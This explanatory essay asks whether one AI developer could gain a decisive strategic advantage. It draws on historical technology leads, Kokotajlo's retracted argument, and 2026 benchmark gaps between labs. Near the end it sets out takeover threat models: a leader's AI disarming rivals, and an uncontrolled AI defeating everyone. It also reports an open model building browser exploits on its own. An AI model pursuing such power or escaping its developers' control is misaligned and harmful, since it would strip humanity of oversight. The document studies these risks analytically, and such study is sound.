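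The size of a lead also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale. The same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength, which is also a reasonable scale. Saying that one AI is "ten times as capable" as another therefore means little without specifying a measure, such as the number of copies it can run or the time it needs for a task.

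Growth equations don't determine how large a ratio is decisive either. Even fifty times as many assemblers might not be enough against a rival with nuclear missiles. The rival in these models also never changes its plans. It doesn't steal the leader's code, ally with other laggards, or bomb a data centre when it realises it has only a few weeks left.

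## What past technological leads did and did not bring

Growth equations leave out what people choose to do with a lead, so writers on both sides of the dispute study past leads. For each one, they need to know how long it lasted, how rivals caught up, whether the leader could have dominated everyone else, and whether it tried to.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and held a monopoly for about 49 months, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet intelligence gathered information on the American project during the war, but the Soviet government put few resources into a bomb of its own until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin signed a decree that began a crash programme. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first Soviet test came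 20 months after the government's target date but several years before the CIA thought it probable. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* adds that the test surprised even the forecasters who had got the timing roughly right.

After the United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, every other government knew that such a weapon was possible, and the Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project. The Soviet Union still needed four years to test its own bomb. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo took this as evidence that a project can keep a long lead even if its secrets leak.

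The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds, because the United States had few bombs for most of that period. The figures in the table come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on how the Soviet government behaved in those years.

| Year | American nuclear warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
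| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

From 1946 to mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, a team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Over 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 3 kilometres from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to destroy it.

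The Soviet Union was far ahead on land. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month, while the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten against an attack. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some thought two. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported on the likely results of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the committee as finding that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. That December, the Joint Chiefs approved a war plan in which ground campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 were expected to decide the war.

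On these figures, the United States did not have a decisive lead for most of its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* claims more cautiously that it may have had one, or "been in a position to achieve" one by building bombs as fast as possible and then destroying the industry behind any rival programme. The United States also had advantages besides the bomb. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a country that came out of the war relatively unscathed, while Britain neared a financial crisis and the Soviet Union had a huge amount to rebuild.

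The growth of the stockpile supports Bostrom's version. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union had produced enough plutonium for its third bomb only at the end of 1949. The American advantage in usable weapons was therefore larger ten months after the monopoly ended than it had been for most of the monopoly. A country may not have enough of a technology to win during the period when it is the only one that has it.

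### Why the United States did not attack

Some people did want to use the lead. Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In a classified memo of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman a report on the 1946 atomic tests, and the report argued that the United States should be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for his attention and did not try to discredit them.

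The two best-known public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who builds a force to destroy America has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. The Air Force removed him from his post after he recommended preventive war in an interview. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Truman, who later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, rejected the idea.

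The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued against attacking the Soviet Union. An atomic strike would do great damage but probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still occupy most of Eurasia. Winning would then take a long war that destroyed much of Western Europe. The paper also gave moral and political reasons. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, and the victors would struggle to build a satisfactory international order.

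These reasons all favored restraint, so the case cannot show which of them would have been enough alone. Most of them would carry less weight with a leader who could win without bloodshed, and a dictator might not have had the moral ones at all. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore poor evidence that the holder of a much larger lead would also hold back.

The United States also tried to use its lead peacefully. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs and placed uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easily outvoted. He also did not trust the United States, then the only country with the bomb, and saw little reason to accept its offer.

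The American nuclear monopoly did bring some Soviet caution. The Soviet Union dropped its request for an occupation zone in Japan in 1945 and withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946. It blockaded Berlin in 1948 but largely left the Western airlift alone, and eventually ended the blockade without getting what it wanted. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. Holloway found that the bomb also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he feared looking easy to intimidate. Neither effect slowed the Soviet bomb programme.

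### Six races between two countries

Bostrom compared the nuclear race with five others that the superpowers considered strategically important. The table gives his dates for the first three countries in each race and his estimate of the lag between the first two. A multiple-warhead missile can send each of its warheads to a different target.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
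| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
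| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

Three of the lags are under half a year and the other three are between three and five years, so an average would describe none of them well. A lag also depends on what counts as catching up. The dates for the hydrogen bomb are a year apart, but Bostrom gives a lag of 36 months. The one-year gap matches an intermediate type of bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. The 36-month lag matches a test in November 1955 that, according to Holloway, showed the Soviet Union could build a full hydrogen bomb.

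None of these leads let either country dominate the other, and they did not produce many competitors. The United States put a person into space one month after the Soviet Union, but no other country did so for another 42 years. A short gap between the first two projects can prevent a single winner and still leave the world with only two independent solutions.

Some earlier leads were far longer. Bostrom points out that China kept a monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed how to make it, and that Europeans took more than a thousand years to master porcelain. China profited from these secrets, but the leads were not decisive because they gave it no way to stop other countries from developing other technologies.

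Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison to AI, since they need no new factories. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had discovered two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. The British lead lasted several years without outsiders knowing about it, and rivals who don't know they are behind have no reason to hurry, steal or form an alliance.

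### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The early European conquests are the usual example of a small group defeating a large one. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts Hernán Cortés's force at about 400 Spanish soldiers, later more than 1,000, against an Aztec empire of about 6 million people. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire with about 180 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand, and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, including the city-state of Malacca.

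The Spanish lead over the Americas built up over a long period of separate development. People in Europe and Mesopotamia had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, while people in the Americas got them only after Columbus. The conquests took only a few years, leaving the defenders little time to copy European weapons or learn how the invaders fought. Unlike the United States in 1945, the Spanish used their advantage as soon as they could.

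It is much less clear how much of the victory came from technology. Readers in KatjaGrace's group on *Superintelligence* pointed out that the Spanish also took rulers hostage, recruited large numbers of local allies and brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also work through human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war. That is a fair reply about allies, but it suggests that the Spanish acted more as organisers of a rebellion than as a tiny army with better weapons.

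Disease is harder to discount. Around 1526, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro arrived as the war was ending. Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. For the Aztecs, that would mean 1,500 people for each of Cortés's original soldiers, instead of 15,000. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders, its harvest and its ability to organise a defence.

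Africa is a rough test of whether better weapons alone were enough for conquest, and for several centuries they evidently were not. Many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas, but Europeans conquered most of the continent only in the late nineteenth century. Africans had more resistance to the diseases Europeans carried, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine. The Portuguese conquests are better evidence for the power of technology and experience, since Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he took ports, not inland empires.

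Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, said that he was not a historian and that the cases do not prove anything about AI. They show that a small force can be much stronger than its number of soldiers suggests. But neither Spain nor Portugal could have dominated the other European powers, so their victories were decisive only against the people they attacked.

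### The Industrial Revolution

During the Industrial Revolution, whole economies gained power over their neighbours through many inventions, and the gains lasted for generations. The most advanced countries divided much of the world among themselves, but no single country took all of it. AI Impacts attributes this to several leading states keeping one another in check. Kokotajlo thought that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

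Technology leaked too quickly for any one country to pull decades ahead. As Kokotajlo recalled it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and expertise abroad. Because the technology was spread across an entire economy, rivals had thousands of workshops to copy from and skilled workers to hire, and they had decades to do it.

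Many inventions of the period gave their inventors no power over other countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison became rich from electricity without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has electricity. If AI spreads the same way, being first will matter little.

But competition among the leaders did not protect everyone else. A reader of Kokotajlo's work remarked that the technologically advanced countries of Western Europe, as a group, came close to a decisive lead over the rest of the world. The rivalry between Britain and France made little difference to someone living in a colony. The world can have several independent leading powers while most people have no say in any of them.

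### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

In 2019, Kokotajlo used the Industrial Revolution to argue that even gradual progress could give one AI project a decisive lead. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had roughly a 90% chance or better of winning a war against the whole world of thirty years earlier, equivalent to a lead of at least 400 points in chess ratings. He thought Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

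If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a shorter one should be enough when progress is faster. Christiano had said that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought that technology projects often had leads of this size and that an AI company could keep one for several years. Spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as effective, because they would still depend largely on people and ordinary institutions. Investors had also shown that they would fund an unprofitable AI company for years.

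In his scenario, the leader is one year ahead at first and six months ahead later. The essay equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it equals thirty years or more only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. The scenario therefore requires a speed in the upper part of Christiano's range, or a larger lead.

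Kokotajlo later restated the argument with a list of factors. Two could shorten a lead:

- A project that does not sell its innovations loses income, and competitors who do sell theirs may overtake it.
- Spies, hackers, leaks and departing staff give innovations away.

Four could lengthen it:

- Only the project that hoards an innovation can use it.
- Large companies can lobby for regulations that slow their competitors.
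- A known leader attracts talent and investment more easily.
- Success can feed on itself, for example when more users provide more data.

Judging by this list, he thought a lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

The restatement appeared in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), where Kokotajlo explained why the argument was wrong. He had promised to publish an improved version of the original essay within two weeks. In a note later added to the version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he wrote that he never did because he had found a "big mistake" while writing it.

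The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a leader has hoarded 300 ideas and its rivals gain 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and can match the hoard in less than four months. The leader would then need 3,000 hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

Faster progress also shortens the lead time needed for domination, but the argument still fails because the leader must be ahead by the same number of ideas. If a thirty-year lead was decisive at the old pace of 100 ideas a year, the leader needed to be 3,000 ideas ahead. At the new pace of 1,000 a year, a three-year lead would give it the same advantage. A leader that is only 300 ideas ahead has a tenth of what it needs at either pace.

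Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars accelerating in the same way on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the wind provides most of its acceleration, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

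He therefore withdrew the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead, measured in time, through several years of gradual but accelerating progress. He still held that a lead of about four months to three years would probably be decisive at such speeds, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He also still believed that a decisive lead was possible, although he told a reader that the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion when progress is spread across many projects. The review doesn't give a new figure to replace his earlier estimate of at least 30%.

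The correction would mostly not apply to a project that makes a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not need to fight its government if AI-assisted lobbying and activism could give it control of that government.

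Another reader suggested that research might speed up much more than spying and staff moves, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would outweigh the effect he had missed. He ended up thinking a decisive lead was probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, a much weaker claim than the one he started with.

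### How far the cases can be trusted

Writers picked most of these cases because they were dramatic. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb one of the most famous and well-studied examples of a transformative technology. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, and seldom mention expeditions that failed. A list of famous leads is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary lead becomes decisive.

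There are also very few cases. None of Bostrom's six races ended in domination, but if each had independently had a 39% chance of ending that way, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. The races were also not independent, since the same two countries came first and second in all of them during the same long rivalry. Some feature of that rivalry may have prevented domination in all six.

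Historians also disagree about what happened. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the usual account of American nuclear policy is often incomplete or wrong, partly because the scholars who shaped it lacked access to important archives. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin, 2019) adds that good historians accept uncertainty and are wary of general lessons, which frustrates policymakers who want such lessons.

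The biggest difference from AI is that none of these technologies could do research. The factories that built 170 bombs by 1949 did not make American physicists better at designing the next weapon. Industrial machines did help people make better machines, but this took decades and involved whole economies that rivals could copy.

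## What the gaps between AI developers show

Even a small lead could matter in a technology that can do research. Most measurements of leads in AI use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

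### The companies in front

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3).

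The lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Training a large model usually takes months, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have built its model in response. The two companies had probably been close all along, and Anthropic looked four months ahead because it released its model first.

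Differences of a few points are also uncertain. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models. It first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and had raised it to 169 by November. Bogaart and colleagues estimate only a 72% chance that Astra is really more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

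Which developer leads also depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Lee found it three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The model came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but did badly at software engineering. A company that wants AI to speed up its own research may care more about programming than about the overall score.

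No recent model has led for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Companies have stayed in front for longer than individual models, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. On Epoch's later figures, an OpenAI model held first place on 596 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, or 94% of the time, and a Google model held it on the other 39. But OpenAI did not pull away. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it was almost six points ahead of its nearest rival, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Anthropic passed it 47 days later, by less than a point.

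Google's best model fell from less than two points behind the record in February 2026 to more than five behind in August. But in October, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Fable 5.1 and just behind the two leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So at least three companies have been close enough that any of them could have taken the lead with its next model.

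### The companies behind them

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that training produced. To measure how far these models trail the best models of any kind, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

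Epoch's standard for catching up favored the open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch estimated them many times from different samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

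Open models also tend to lag further behind on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests. One comparison across 17 tests found them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

American companies have built every record-holding model since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The exact figure depends on how one handles the jumps between releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three methods: comparing the follower with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

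The method of measurement changes the estimated lag for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. K3 scored 157.3. The American record had reached 156.2 on 5 February and 158.6 on 5 March, so K3 was 5.3 months behind the record it beat and 4.4 months behind the one it didn't. Epoch's trend line passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. All three lags are shorter than the previous average for Chinese models.

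The table adds results for two narrower abilities from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who is behind | Ability | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
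| Chinese models | General | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | General | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute estimated a similar gap in cybersecurity, with the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier.

Dangerous abilities also spread quickly when lags are short. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3, running on an isolated computer without human help, did this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser and built a working attack on each for about $1,000. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If defenders get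 the best closed models first, they have about half a year to repair such flaws before attackers can run an equally good model with no restrictions.

### What public scores leave out

All these figures describe models that companies have chosen to show. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest of these models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

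Followers could be much further behind than public scores suggest if the leaders have hidden models. If the leaders' best internal models were 10 points better than their public ones, a follower that seemed 8 points behind would be 18 points behind, or about 15 months. Followers may also have hidden models, which would narrow the gap. Public scores also don't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are equally good. One company could be well ahead without any outsider knowing, as the British cryptographers were in the 1970s.

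A company that kept its best model for its own research would also be doing roughly what Hanson's imaginary UberTool did. The company's rivals could not buy the model, test it or train their own systems on its answers.

Access can differ even after a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Companies also choose when to release their models, as they wait for safety tests, respond to rivals and sometimes delay work voluntarily.

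A high test score also does not by itself give a developer power over a rival. Epoch's staff gave AI models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They explain that test designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Hong later found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short of that standard is unlikely to let its owner overpower a government unaided. But an attack on computer networks might need only one very strong ability, which an average over many office tasks would not reveal.

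### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The best direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI chooses experiments. For eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding program ran every experiment. The results therefore depended on judgement about what to try, not on programming speed.

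Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. The experts' best attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Opus 5.5's to get equally far. The models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that they matched the best experts only around the middle of 2026.

That effect is large, and it matters because computing power for experiments is one of the main limits on AI research. But eight problems are a small sample, and a laboratory also has to decide which problems are worth solving, build large systems and wait for long training runs. Anthropic also sells access to Opus 5.5, so its rivals may get much of the same benefit, unless it is keeping something better private.

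In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research as a whole, and this was the main reason it shortened its forecasts. The estimate addresses the question more directly than a test on eight problems does, but it covers only one company and was made by outsiders. Insiders have made less precise claims. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted.

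Epoch AI's index shows little sign before late 2026 of AI progress that feeds on itself. Epoch AI found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, but a single speed-up is not yet self-reinforcing progress. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more training by trial and error. From September 2024 to June 2026, the index followed a fairly straight line. Progress could still be accelerating on another measure, such as the number of researchers a model can replace.

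Fable 5.2 scored 174, higher than Epoch's trend predicted. In September, the trend pointed to a record of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, and would not have reached 174 until about April 2027. AI's help with research might explain the high score, but so might an unusually good model or Epoch's recalculation of its scores. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point".

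If AI made everyone's research ten times as fast, a rival that stayed four months behind the leader would be about 47 points behind, almost the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. But if the leader's advantage is a fixed stock of secret ideas, Kokotajlo's correction applies, because the faster rivals would find those ideas in about 12 days and the gap would still be only five points. The larger gap is more likely if the leader speeds up its research months before anyone else and doesn't share the tools.

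### Algorithms, chips and what leaks

A lead in algorithms should be easier to lose than a lead in chips, which stay in the data centre. Besides the usual kinds of spillover, a rival can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation.

OpenAI made one of the biggest advances of the decade with its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it released in September 2024 without publishing the full method. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor with fewer chips, released R1, a reasoning model built with a similar method, 130 days later. R1 scored higher than both of those models but lower than the full o1, which had come out in December.

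Computing power is much less evenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so this sevenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth. Yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, and K3 was about five months behind. Leaking algorithms probably explain part of this. The computing gap between any two developers may also be smaller than the gap between the countries, because American companies divide their country's chips among themselves and some Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

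Algorithms also seem to have contributed more to recent progress than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set records, and public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are five months old needs about 2.1 times as much computing power to get the same result.

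Kaplan's account seems to favour pluralism, since most of what puts a leader ahead can leak. But a lead in algorithms is also easier to hide than a lead in chips, which outsiders can count more easily. Kaplan adds that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower that copies the leader's ideas may still lack the machines to develop new ones. If AI systems take over the research, the company with the most chips will be able to run the most AI researchers, and its lead will depend less on secrets that can leak.

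### Short and long forecasts

How long the present gaps will matter depends on how soon AI can do research without people. In its November update, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down substantially. Previously, even the project's forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of seeing it before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

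The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The forecasts differ partly because replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than automating all work. But Erdil's 20% for before 2029 is still well below most of the AI Futures Project's range for a year earlier.

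If the short forecast is right, the competitors will probably be today's leaders, with leads of days or months over each other and about half a year over the rest. They will also have about the same chips as now, because new data centres and factories take years to build. Under Erdil's median forecast, the order has more than 13 years to change. GPT-4 led by almost a year in 2023, but we can't infer from that lead who is ahead today. A government that expects the short forecast has to worry about particular companies, while one that expects the long forecast has time to affect who has chips and how widely research is shared.

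Neither forecast shows whether one developer would gain a decisive lead. AI could replace researchers at four companies within the same month in 2027, or in 2040 at one company that had kept its work secret for two years.

### Scoring the predictions of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated before any of these systems existed, so later progress has tested some of their arguments. In 2023, a reviewer went through the debate and its sequels up to 2013 and asked, for each prediction, which man's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome. The table gives the results.

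| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-written store of common sense, a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, who thought it was not |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought they could |
| Would an improvement to one AI also help others? | Hanson, who thought it would |
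| Would capable AI need enormous computing power? | Hanson, who gave it more weight |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Unclear |
| Would a few deep insights be enough? | Unclear |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky, but that other ways of weighing the questions could make them about equal or put Hanson far ahead. The reviewer gave heavy weight to the result on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one, but progress after 2012 relied on ever larger training runs.

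Readers disputed several of the scores. One would have scored the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because developers mostly train each model from scratch instead of reusing what an earlier one learned. Merging two models usually works only if they started from the same partly trained version. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips, which would make algorithms more important than the reviewer allowed. A third thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, should not have worked at all. The predictions were probably too vague to test well if people still disagree about who was right after seeing the evidence.

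Events since 2023 have supported both men's views. Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress restores some support for Yudkowsky's position on computing power. A desktop doing 100 billion operations a second would still need about 32 million years to do 10²⁶ of them. Yudkowsky's guess was about running a mind, which takes far less computing power than training one, but nobody has yet found a way to get such a mind without training it.

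Reasoning models fit parts of both views. The record rose by about 6 points a year before them and 14 a year afterwards, so one broad idea seems to have made a large difference, as Yudkowsky expected of deep insights. But DeepSeek had its own version within months, as Hanson expected of useful improvements. The leading models still begin by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which favours Hanson's view. But they then improve through trial and error, and can go beyond what people have written. Anthropic says that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

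Frequent changes of leader, common methods and short lags between developers are closer to Hanson's picture than to a single project in a basement. But the biggest prediction, Yudkowsky's sudden jump once an AI could do most of the work of improving itself, remains untested. If he was right, the years before the jump could still have looked much like the ones since 2023.

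## Whether rivals can stop a leader from taking control

A developer that made the jump Yudkowsky expected would have by far the best AI in the world, but rival governments would still have armies, spies and nuclear weapons. The developer would have to overcome these to take control, and the governments might attack before it was ready.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who expect the leader to succeed, a view it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine adds a military step to the earlier argument about self-improvement. The leader uses its AI to invent and mass-produce weapons, then disarms its rivals with little harm to itself, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI. Someone who accepts the rest but rejects that assumption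 should expect the leader to lose along with everyone else, a view the paper calls the extinction doctrine.

Some developers have expected an early lead to become permanent. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It is too early to judge this prediction. But at least three companies were close to the front in late 2026, so there may be more than one winner even if it comes true.

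Other believers hope the leader can win without a fight. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. China would stay independent only as long as the United States kept its promise.

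### From the best AI to control of the world

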